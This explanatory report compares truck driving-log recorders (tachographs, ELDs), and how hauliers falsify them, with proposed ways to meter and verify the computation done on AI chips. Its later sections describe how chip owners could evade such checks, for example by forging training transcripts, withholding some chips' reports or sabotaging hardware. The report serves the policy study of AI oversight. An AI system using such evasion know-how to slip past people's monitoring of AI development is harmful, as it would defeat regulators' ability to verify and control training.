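Independent certification would keep out devices that never met the requirements. It would be less effective against a provider that submits a compliant version for testing and changes the software a month later, so the continuing reviews matter. Those reviews could still miss a support desk that edits logs by hand, because the misconduct would be in how the staff use the software.

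Fraud detection could start with the files that officers already request. FMCSA's server, which already checks each file for errors, could also divide distance by time and warn the officer about a truck that apparently averaged 130 miles per hour. Providers that falsify logs would soon choose more plausible speeds, but each extra check makes a false log harder to keep consistent with fuel receipts and delivery times.

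The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) has often disagreed with ATA about ELDs, and its lawsuit ended FMCSA's 2010 rule on electronic recorders. Yet both associations supported the November removals, according to Guthrie (2026) in *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*. Honest drivers lose work to competitors who can drive 14 hours and log ten, but they lose money when FMCSA revokes a device they have paid for. Supporting the removals does not commit OOIDA to ATA's certification plan, whose costs ELD makers would probably pass on to drivers.

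Device makers are likely to disagree about independent certification. A maker that also sells in Canada has already put a product through it and would gain if cheaper, non-compliant rivals disappeared. A small American maker would face a new expense and a delay before each launch. Makers that license someone else's platform might be able to share one certificate, but only if the certifying body treated their products as the same device.

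### Would a different channel have prevented the fraud?

The American cases suggest that cheating depended more on who controlled the log and who vouched for the device than on how the log reached the officer. One way to test this is to ask whether each kind of cheating would still have worked if the driver had handed over the file on a USB stick.

| Method | Where the false data enter | Would it work with USB? | What could stop or expose it |
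|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing driving time on request | Stored log | Yes | Signing entries in the truck, with a key the provider cannot use |
| Stretching speeds to shorten driving time | Stored log | Yes | Comparing miles with hours |
| Inventing a co-driver | Driver account | Yes | Identity cards issued by an authority |
| Sending a false log during an inspection | Transfer | Probably | Signing entries in the truck; comparing the file with the screen |
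| Blocking a tachograph's motion sensor | Before signature | Yes | A second source of motion data; physical inspection |

Another known way to cheat an ELD is to invent a co-driver. The log then splits one person's driving between two names, so neither appears to exceed the hours limit. Doing the same in Europe requires a second real driver card, which is harder to get than a second account.

The transfer method matters most when a provider sends a false log during an inspection. With web services or email, the file may pass through the provider's server, which gives the provider a last chance to replace it while the officer waits. A USB stick avoids the server, but the provider may also have written the software that saves the file to the stick, so a dishonest provider could build the substitution into the device.

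A European tachograph file has the same signature whether it is sent by cable or over a mobile network. An American ELD can also send its log over a mobile network, but the provider may be able to rewrite the log first. Since both files can travel the same way, the difference in protection comes from who controls the stored data. This conclusion is based on how the two systems work, and nobody appears to have measured how often each kind of file is false.

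Remote access did contribute to the American fraud in one way. Support staff could erase a truck's driving time while it was moving only because they could change the log remotely, whether in the device or on a server. An inspection only requires someone to read the log, so a regulator could ban remote changes to stored entries and still allow remote retrieval, as the EU does.

The evidence about certification is weaker than the evidence about control of the log. FMCSA accepted makers' own declarations and later found many devices that did not comply, but that doesn't show how many an independent laboratory would have caught. Official testing can fail when a maker sets out to cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. An ELD maker could try something similar, or wait until the laboratory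 had finished and alter the device afterwards.

Comparing Canada with the United States would be a better test. Hauliers in both countries use much the same technology, often from the same providers, but in Canada a third party must certify the devices. If inspectors in both countries looked for tampering in the same way and found much less of it with Canadian-certified devices, that would support ATA's central proposal. The Roadcheck total of 146 orders covers all of North America, so it cannot be used for this comparison until CVSA separates the figures by country and by device.

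## What privacy and cost allow

A regulator could require every truck to send its full log to the authorities each night over the mobile networks that companies already use for remote downloads. Officers would no longer have to rely on a company's archive or wait for a driver to transfer a file. Neither the EU nor the United States requires this. A driving log shows when a driver starts work, when they rest and roughly where they are, so lawmakers and judges have asked what the state needs it for and how employers might misuse it.

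### Data protection in the EU

The European Commission proposed remote reading in July 2011, as part of a revision that it expected to save companies over €500 million a year, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Towards new tachograph rules* (2014). The European Data Protection Supervisor (2011), an independent authority that advises the EU institutions on privacy, acknowledged the convenience but warned that the draft would give authorities "constant direct access to the data stored in tachographs".

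Such access is hard to reconcile with two principles of EU data protection law. Purpose limitation means an authority may not collect personal data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Proportionality means it may not collect more than the purpose requires, and an officer choosing which truck to stop doesn't need a month of the driver's rest periods.

The draft listed data that a truck must not send. The Supervisor asked for an exhaustive list of what it may send, because a list of forbidden items would have let trucks send any new kind of data until lawmakers forbade it. cep's *Smart Tachographs (Regulation)* (2014), a think tank's policy brief, also argued that the law had to specify the data. The Supervisor also opposed automatic fines, because drivers do not know when an officer is reading their tachograph remotely and cannot explain an odd result until the officer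 stops them. Lawmakers accepted both of the Supervisor's requests in Article 9, but let officers keep a reading for three hours instead of the two in the draft.

Article 7 applies the same principles to everything a tachograph records. Member states must ensure that authorities process personal data only to check compliance with a list of EU laws. Article 8 limits tracking. A smart tachograph may need frequent satellite positions to check its motion sensor, but no user is allowed to see them, and the device must delete them once it no longer needs them.

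However, purpose limitation protects drivers only as far as lawmakers keep the list of permitted purposes short, and the European Union's list has grown. In 2014 it named three laws, on driving times, working time and speed limiters. Since the 2020 amendment it has named ten, including laws on the licensing of hauliers, cabotage (domestic haulage by a foreign company) and the working conditions of drivers posted abroad.

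These rules also restrain authorities more than employers. The Supervisor wanted a ban on devices whose main purpose is to let employers watch drivers in real time, but Article 7 contains no such ban. Article 10 does require a driver's verifiable consent before an external device can read personal data through the tachograph's interface. The Supervisor had doubted that consent would protect drivers much, because an employer could pressure them into agreeing.

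### The 2011 ruling on harassment

In the United States, the first recorder rule failed over the issue of employer misuse. A 1988 law required the government to ensure that companies did not use monitoring devices to harass drivers, though they could use them to monitor productivity. FMCSA's 2010 rule would have required any company whose rate of hours violations exceeded 10 per cent in a single review to put recorders in all its trucks for two years.

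OOIDA and three drivers challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA*, Wood (2011) wrote for the court that the word "harass" appeared only once in the rulemaking. FMCSA argued that its assessment of privacy had covered the subject, but the court held that privacy and harassment were separate problems. The Teamsters union and others had told FMCSA that companies with live data pressed tired drivers to keep going, which a company can do even if nobody outside it sees the data.

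FMCSA's lawyer also told the court that companies would use the recorders only to monitor productivity, although the agency had written in the rule that they were for safety, not productivity. The court struck down the rule without deciding whether compulsory recorders were unreasonable searches. FMCSA chose not to appeal, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Will Rewrite EOBR Rule to Address Court's Concerns* (2011).

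### The 2016 ruling on searches

In 2012, Congress ordered FMCSA to make ELDs compulsory and to consider drivers' privacy in doing so. This time the agency surveyed drivers and held public sessions on harassment. Its 2015 rule forbids companies from using ELD information in ways they know, or should know, will lead a driver to break the hours limits or to drive while ill or exhausted. An ELD must have a mute button or volume control so that company messages do not wake a driver in the sleeper berth. Drivers can also file complaints.

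OOIDA and two drivers sued again and lost on all five of their arguments. Two of the arguments conflicted, because OOIDA and the drivers wanted ELDs to record every change of activity automatically but also wanted more protection for drivers. Hamilton (2016), in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation*, pointed out that a device would need something like constant video or monitoring of the driver's body to tell work from rest without the driver's help. The court called such devices "breathtakingly invasive" and did not believe Congress had wanted them.

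The argument about searches rested on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Officers normally need a warrant, but there is an exception for "pervasively regulated" industries. The court placed trucking among them because it is dangerous and the federal government has limited drivers' hours since 1935. Inspections in such an industry must still meet three conditions:

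- The government must have a substantial interest. The court accepted road safety.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary. The court cited widespread falsification of paper logs.
- The rules must do the job of a warrant, by telling people what officers may inspect and limiting the officers' discretion. Under the ELD rule, officers may look only at the ELD data, and FMCSA had issued a memorandum that restricted their use to enforcing the hours limits.

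The court also reasoned that any search takes place when an officer reads the log, not when the ELD records it, so ELDs changed little for drivers who had always had to show their paper logs. OOIDA asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that neither federal nor state rules provided a real substitute for a warrant (FreightWaves, *OOIDA asks Supreme Court to review ELD mandate case*). The Supreme Court declined on 12 June 2017, which made the ruling final (Holland & Knight, 2017).

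Nobody asked the judges whether FMCSA could routinely collect every log, and some of the facts they relied on would no longer hold if it did. They noted that drivers and companies, not FMCSA, keep the data, and that officers read logs during roadside inspections and audits. FMCSA expected the rule to affect 3.5 million drivers. If each worked 250 days a year, nightly uploads would give the government 875 million daily logs a year. That is about 260 times what officers were receiving in 2019, when 35,000 files a month, at eight days per file, came to about 3.4 million daily logs a year.

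### What drivers, hauliers and campaigners want

European drivers' unions have asked for tachographs to record more. The European Transport Workers' Federation, or ETF (2018), called the smart tachograph the only viable tool for controlling cabotage and establishing where drivers really work. The alternative under discussion was for drivers to record manually which country they were in at every stop. The federation expected employers to order drivers not to make these entries, and officers to penalise the drivers for the missing records. It also defends manual entries for loading and other work, because drivers without proof of that work may be paid only for the hours they drive.

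ETF's *Simplification in road transport* (2026) accepts remote reading as a complement to random and systematic checks but not as a replacement. The federation fears that the owner of a company with a bad record will close it and open a new one that looks low-risk. This objection applies more to risk ratings than to radio readings, since a manipulated tachograph can set off a warning no matter who owns the truck. The federation says that IRU, the international hauliers' association, supports remote screening. Law-abiding hauliers have an interest in fewer stops.

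American hauliers disagreed about the ELD rule. ATA hailed it as "historic", while OOIDA warned that it could harm the industry more than anything else FMCSA had done, according to McGuireWoods' *FMCSA E Logging Rule Challenge* (2015). OOIDA also denied that the devices would improve safety, according to Dills's *OOIDA hits FMCSA with lawsuit to block ELD mandate* (2016). The associations disagreed partly because they represent different members. In congressional testimony, Schnautz (2015) cited government data showing that nearly 90 per cent of US haulage companies had six trucks or fewer, and that about half of those working across state lines had one truck and one driver. Self-employed drivers have no employer to fear, so they object mostly to monitoring by the state.

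Safety campaigners wanted recorders sooner and with fewer ways to avoid them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged FMCSA's 2003 rule on driving hours, and in 2004 another appeals court criticised the agency for deciding against compulsory recorders without testing any. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety later wanted storage on the device. Neither this storage nor compulsory recorders would require sending logs to the government continuously.

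### Who pays

FMCSA estimated the yearly costs and benefits of the ELD rule both for all drivers subject to the hours limits and for only those who had to keep a detailed log, and it chose the smaller group.

| Yearly estimate, $ million (2013 prices) | All drivers under the limits | Only drivers who keep logs |
|---|---|---|
| New ELDs | 1,336 | 1,032 |
| Keeping to the hours limits | 929 | 790 |
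| Total cost, including smaller items | 2,280 | 1,836 |
| Savings on paperwork | 2,438 | 2,438 |
| Savings from fewer crashes | 687 | 572 |
| Net benefit | 844 | 1,174 |

Covering everyone would have cost another $444 million a year and saved only another $115 million by reducing crashes. For the group FMCSA chose, the savings from fewer crashes cover less than a third of the cost. The mandate pays for itself because drivers and companies spend less time on paperwork, and they would save that time whether or not the government received a log.

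Nearly all of the cost falls on the industry. Training and equipment for officers cost about $3 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the total. New ELDs cost about $295 a year for each of the 3.5 million drivers. Choosing a device with only local transfer can save money by avoiding a monthly subscription. If the subscription costs $20 a month, a one-truck operator would save $240 a year. A large fleet would probably save less per truck, because it needs a connection anyway to manage its vehicles.

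In Europe, the main expense has been replacing older tachographs. Under the 2014 regulation, trucks that work abroad had until 2034 to get a smart tachograph, by which time many older trucks would have left service. In 2020, the European Union moved that deadline up to the end of 2024 and gave trucks with version 1 of the smart tachograph until August 2025 to replace it. A company that bought a truck with version 1 for international work in July 2019 therefore had to replace the tachograph after six years.

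According to Salisbury's *Tachograph rules change* (2026), operators estimate that a retrofit costs several thousand pounds per vehicle, including installation, changes to fleet systems and time off the road. Pulse-Z's *Why the Tachograph 2.0 matters* puts the cost of upgrading fleets across the EU at hundreds of millions of euros. Both figures are rough, and they cover the whole device, so they do not show how much the radio link adds.

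Prices for roadside readers are hard to find, but authorities need far fewer readers than operators need tachographs. If a reader cost €10,000, the 30 that Spain gave its Civil Guard would cost as much as retrofitting 100 trucks at €3,000 each. The law requires states to equip their officers only "to an appropriate extent", so a government can save money by buying few readers, while companies must fit the radio in every new truck.

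### The extension to vans

Vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes that carry goods abroad came under the driving limits on 1 July 2026 and must also have a version 2 smart tachograph. A firm carrying its own goods may be exempt if driving is not the driver's main job. If fitting a tachograph costs the same in a van as in a truck, the expense is larger relative to the van's value and the load it carries.

Many fleets seem to have missed the date. The only available figure is Auto24's rough estimate of a third. VerkehrsRundschau's *Viele Betriebe haben das Mobilitätspaket I noch nicht umgesetzt* also reports that some fleets were clearly behind on their plans to fit version 2.

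In *New rules for vans from 1 July 2026*, the ETF welcomes the extension but wants it to cover all professional goods transport, whatever the vehicle's weight. A company can avoid the tachograph by using vans below the 2.5-tonne threshold. Removing the threshold would bring in many small firms, for which the cost per vehicle matters most.

### Does sending less data mean catching fewer offenders?

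The EU's short list of warnings must limit detection to some extent, because it gives officers no overview of trucks they have never stopped or read by radio. With nightly uploads, software could find driving without a card in those trucks too.

The loss is smaller when officers are only choosing which truck to stop, because they can download the full record from any truck they do stop. In the earlier invented example, 100 inspections of flagged trucks found 24 manipulated ones. If extra data let officers flag 400 of the 500 manipulated trucks instead of 300, 100 inspections would find 30. If the data instead eliminated half of the 950 false alarms, for instance by showing that a power cut happened during a workshop visit, 100 inspections would find 39. Officers with limited time gain more here from ruling out trucks that weren't manipulated than from flagging more that were. More detail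 about the equipment could help them rule out those trucks, and it reveals less about the driver than a log of work and rest.

Supporters of the short list can reply that a more ambitious system might never have become law. The European evidence for this is circumstantial. Lawmakers adopted the limits the privacy authority had asked for, but that does not prove they would have rejected a longer list. The American evidence that ignoring drivers' objections can delay a mandate is stronger. Companies would have had to comply with the 2010 rule from June 2012, but FMCSA did not begin enforcing its replacement until December 2017. The later mandate covers far more drivers, which partly makes up for the delay.

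The radio signal started small, but version 2 added driving times to it. A driver who learned in 2019 that the radio was used to check for tampering may now drive a truck that also transmits how long they have been at the wheel.

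## How usage records of AI chips might be collected

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so lawmakers have used the amount of computation as a rough guide to which models need oversight. A usage record is a log, kept on or near an AI chip, of how much computation the chip did and when. Outsiders could use these logs to check what a company says about its training runs.

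### Why anyone would want usage records

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators have had to rely on developers' own figures. Neither the EU, the United States nor the UK has set up an independent technical way to check them.

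Watching a data centre from outside would not show whether the model being trained there was beneficial or harmful. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal use take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The problem is harder between countries. Two governments might both prefer to limit dangerous training, but each would hesitate if it could not tell whether the other was cheating.

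Usage records would not cover every risk. Shavit's scheme does not apply to small training runs, which can use consumer hardware. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy its weights without leaving a trace and run it on ordinary graphics chips.

### What exists at the end of 2026

No law requires AI chips to keep usage records, and Ansari reports that nobody has a working prototype of an on-chip meter good enough for governance. But some of the raw data already exist. To bill customers, cloud companies record how many chip-hours each one uses. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters for operations, memory accesses and power consumption.

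Nvidia also supplies management software that shows data-centre operators how their chips are connected and running. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that this software may be the easiest source of information about a cooperative company. They doubt that a regulator could rely on it if the operator wanted to cheat, since tampering with it might take few resources.

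Congress is closer to requiring chips to be traceable than to requiring usage records. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the Chip Security Act, which eight House members introduced in May 2025 to stop chips from reaching China illegally. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

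The bill would require a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location. None of these would show what a chip had computed, so a chip in an approved data centre could take part in any training run and still pass a location check.

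The industry has said different things in public and in private about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

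The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which could give a smuggler time to move chips before inspectors arrive. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed from a lawmaker, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill or voted on it.

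### Logging on the chip and inspecting on site

Shavit's 2023 paper first proposed that chips could log traces of training and that inspectors could check a sample of them. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The times must be random, or the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The owner stores the copy. The firmware computes a hash of it, a short digest like the one a vehicle unit signs, and keeps the hash where the owner cannot rewrite it.

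An inspector cannot tell from the hash alone what the chip was training, so the owner also has to keep a transcript of each run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. If the transcript is genuine, repeating the training it describes should produce weights that match the hash. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run, so inspectors would have to repeat only parts. Researchers do not yet know how to prevent an owner from forging a transcript that passes such a partial check.

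The inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads the hashes and looks for physical tampering. This can happen at the data centre, or the owner can send the chip to a neutral site. Without the serial number check, an owner could substitute a compliant chip for the one selected. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, since inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about.

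Inspectors would need to check only a few chips to catch a very large run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses about 4,030 of them for a year on a forbidden run. If each chip saves a copy once every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the chips in the run will save at least one in any 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.8 per cent chance of holding evidence. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all lack evidence is 0.962ⁿ, which falls below 10 per cent at 60 chips. Inspecting five chips a month for the year would therefore give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

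Copies saved before the run reaches the legal limit do not prove a violation, because the owner could still have stopped in time. The year in the example must therefore count only training after the limit, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. Smaller runs are also much harder to find. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need only ten H100s for a year. To catch it among the same 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year.

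Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch training runs of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the number of chips, and there may now be more than ten million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

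Shavit would prefer chips to report their logs remotely, and thinks this might be enough to deter most owners. The scheme includes on-site inspections because a government or rich company with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its built-in protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector could see afterwards. Even with inspections, the chip can report the hash remotely by signing it and sending it to a trusted server, in which case it cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt. It can also store the hash, which suits a data centre cut off from outside networks.

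AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and firmware cannot easily identify which jobs to log. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the owner let them monitor.

### Sending signed counts to a distant checker

Remote reporting relies on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state, which a distant party can check. O'Gara and colleagues use it to report how much computation a chip has done. A meter on the chip counts clock cycles or another measure of activity, ideally inside an area that the chip's other software cannot alter. The chip signs the count with its secret key, as a vehicle unit signs its data, and the regulator checks the signature with the matching public key.

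A regulator could add up the counts for a whole training run without seeing the model or its training data. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice the EU threshold.

Valid signatures do not prove that the report is complete. If the company submitted counts from only 4,000 of those chips, the total would be 0.8 × 10²⁵, under the threshold, and every signature would still be valid. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want chips to verify which other chips they are connected to. A company could also spread a run over several data centres or cloud providers, so no single regulator or provider would see the total.

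Baker and colleagues suggest other ways to expose missing reports. Each chip could keep a tamper-resistant tally of the statements it has signed, so a regulator who received 90 of 100 would know ten were missing. The regulator could also compare the reported chip-hours with the number expected from the company's chips. A stricter option would disable some of a chip's functions unless it received confirmation that its report had arrived.

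O'Gara and colleagues favour remote reports because they could give regulators reliable figures without exposing trade secrets, even when rivals distrust each other. They also argue that manufacturers would have a commercial reason to cooperate, because governments confident about how foreign customers use chips might have less reason to extend export bans to more countries.

Some meters can be much harder to defeat than others. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a design by James Petrie and colleagues, would put a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, and could count operations without counting any twice. It could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping work that the owner had no permission to do. Ansari compares FlexHEGs with two other designs.

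| Design | How it would count | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks within the chip | Each block deducts work from a licensed allowance | An attacker has to defeat many blocks | The blocks have no shared protective enclosure |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor monitors the chip | Only one processor needs physical protection | That processor is a single point of failure and may slow the chip |
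| Existing performance counters | Modified firmware reads counters already on the chip | Lowest cost | The counters were built for debugging, not to resist tampering |

Each small block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari considers existing counters good enough for early use within one country, where cloud providers cooperate, and recommends the enclosed processor where regulators need more assurance.

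The main objection to all remote reporting is that the owner holds the equipment that produces the evidence. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. They add that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for protecting data and verifying software. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the hardware usually last as long as the chip. Replacing four million H100s to remove such a flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

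### Keeping confidential data in the building

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has published a design for countries that do not trust each other's chips at all. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes leaving the AI chips unchanged and adding separate devices, called network taps, to the network cables. The taps capture data passing in and out of a group of AI servers, such as customers' requests and the model's answers. The data stay in the building, and only hashes are sent to the other country.

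Cankaya describes one check as follows:

1. The tap hashes the data in small groups of packets, without interpreting them. A splitter in the optical fibre gives both countries the same stream of hashes.
2. The owner recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the data, to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else. It keeps the data, together with a list of what the servers were doing at each time.
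3. Later, the other country picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The owner puts the data into a sealed computing facility inside its own building. Each country has its own trusted computer there.
5. Both computers check that the data match the hashes, then repeat the work that the owner claims to have done and test whether it was allowed.
6. If the two computers agree, the facility releases a short result, by default just the hashes it has checked and found in order.

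The owner fails the check if it cannot supply data that match a hash. If repeating the work gives a different output, or if the computers give conflicting results, the countries have to investigate. The cause may be cheating, a software fault, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Deliberate faults can also leak information, one bit at a time, so the countries would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

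Cankaya's design keeps the data in the building because they contain customers' information and business secrets, and rules out sending them abroad even if encrypted. It doesn't rely on signed reports from the AI chips because neither country could be sure who had interfered with the chips. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits. Such changes are very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Under Cankaya's design, both countries need to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as the glass splitter.

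Cankaya wants equipment that countries could build from existing parts and install in weeks or months, since new chips take years to produce. It should preferably cost less than 1 per cent as much as the AI hardware. The two computers repeat the work because Cankaya expects total operation counts to be too crude to reveal secret development between rival states. Repeating the work could show, for example, whether an approved model was helping someone with a banned task, which a count would not.

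Collecting this much detail would require guards, cameras or sensors to watch the building continuously, because an extra cable could carry data around the taps. The volume of data is also a problem. By Baker and colleagues' figures, a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Cankaya's design avoids the busiest links, which connect the chips to each other, and taps the slower ones that carry requests and answers. The system then has to infer what the chips did from this traffic, with optional checks of their memory.

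The paper is a working draft that includes a request for corrections from experts, and nobody has built the full system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) is a related proposal to put the taps on every cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world.

### How close these designs are to use

Baker and colleagues argue that countries should not depend on any one of these methods. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation if the others failed:

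- security features built into AI chips, including signed records of their work;
- network taps, among which they place FlexHEGs;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by national agencies.

The sensors help check the other records. If a company's chips drew twice as much electricity as its declared work should have used, the company has to explain the difference. Estimates of how much electricity the work should have used are imprecise, so a company might still hide a small run within the margin of error.

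The methods that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and anyone involved in a forbidden project of that size might report it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a government could instead use a small, closely watched team, and that AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs. They expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

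Ansari's survey of April 2026 reaches a similar conclusion about the technology. It rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI chips on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates cloud billing records as currently deployable. Software that recognises AI training from power use and other measurements gets the same rating, but only for cooperative companies. The software has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

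On-chip metering falls two categories lower, under "requires R&D", and Ansari counts it among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need most. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if development had started in December 2026, on-chip meters would not be widespread until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

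Equipment separate from the chips could be ready sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would not require a new generation of AI chips, because it would install specialised devices in existing data centres and analyse confidential records in a jointly checked data centre.

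Ansari warns that governments also have limited time to introduce on-chip meters. Governments could currently get meters into most new AI chips by working with a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. If production spreads to more companies and countries before the meters are ready, governments will have to persuade many more manufacturers to include them.

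## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

Regulators of AI chips would have to choose, as road authorities already have, between reading a small amount of data remotely and copying the full record on site. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI chips with tachographs or ELDs. The closest is Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, a magazine article that compares a chip registry to car registries. Any lessons from vehicle recorders are therefore inferences from how the two kinds of equipment work, and nobody has tested them on chips.

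### A small signal that leads to an inspection

European officers use a tachograph's radio warnings to choose which trucks to stop, although no authority has published how many more cheats this catches. The method makes sense where inspections take a lot of work and a little data helps inspectors choose what to inspect. AI chips probably meet both conditions, since adding up some counts takes far less computation than repeating part of a training run.

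The method suits chips better than tachographs in one respect, because a chip could report the amount of computation, which is what the law limits, whereas most tachograph warnings describe the state of the equipment. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using such a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

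A truck passes the reader in a fraction of a second, but a data centre can take all day to send its signal. If each of 100,000 chips sent a 100-byte signed total every day, the site would send ten megabytes a day. The reason to keep the signal short would be confidentiality, because even a daily total could show a rival when a company had started a large training run.

The signal would have the same weakness as the tachograph's, because it would come from equipment held by the people being inspected. Users can reset the performance counters on today's AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues specify that a secure meter must not allow this.

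### No penalty on the signal alone

EU law bans automatic fines because a power cut or a faulty sensor can set off the same warning as fraud. The ban makes sense only if honest operators set off warnings fairly often and an inspection can clear them.

Honest chip owners would set off warnings too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The meter would give the same total whether the company had hidden something or its chips had repeated some calculations to save memory, which is common in training.

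Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator respond to such ambiguous findings by first asking for an explanation. If that failed, it could investigate the site more closely, for instance by sampling more chips, and then ask for more intrusive tests than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues assume a price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price, pausing a site with 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million. A roadside stop costs far less, so the case against acting automatically is stronger for chips than for vehicles.

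Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that nobody could hide a serious violation behind a series of small anomalies. The road rule takes the opposite approach, but a road officer can nearly always settle an ambiguous finding by inspecting the truck, while a government might refuse to let inspectors into a data centre.

### Silence as an offence

In the EU it is an offence to disconnect or mask a tachograph's antenna, whatever the reading would have shown. Similarly, in the United States, a company that keeps using a revoked ELD after the deadline counts as operating without one, according to CCJ's *Five more ELDs lose certification from FMCSA*.

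Such rules work best when compliant equipment rarely fails to respond. On the road, a missing response is weak evidence of a violation because many older trucks have no radio. Chips would have the same problem at first. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features. A regulator would need a list of which chips should report, much as an officer can check a truck's registration date to see whether it should have a radio. Once most chips had meters, a missing response would be stronger evidence than it is on the road, because data centres don't move in and out of network coverage.

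Shavit compares an owner who refuses verification to a company that refuses a financial audit, and would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal itself a violation, so that the regulator would not have to prove what an unverified chip had been used for.

CNAS (2024), a US security think tank, proposes a stronger sanction. A chip would need a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically, and an owner who refused a legally required check could lose the key. Trucks face no comparable sanction and still run when the tachograph is faulty. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets a foreign power switch the chips off, and points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down nuclear plants.

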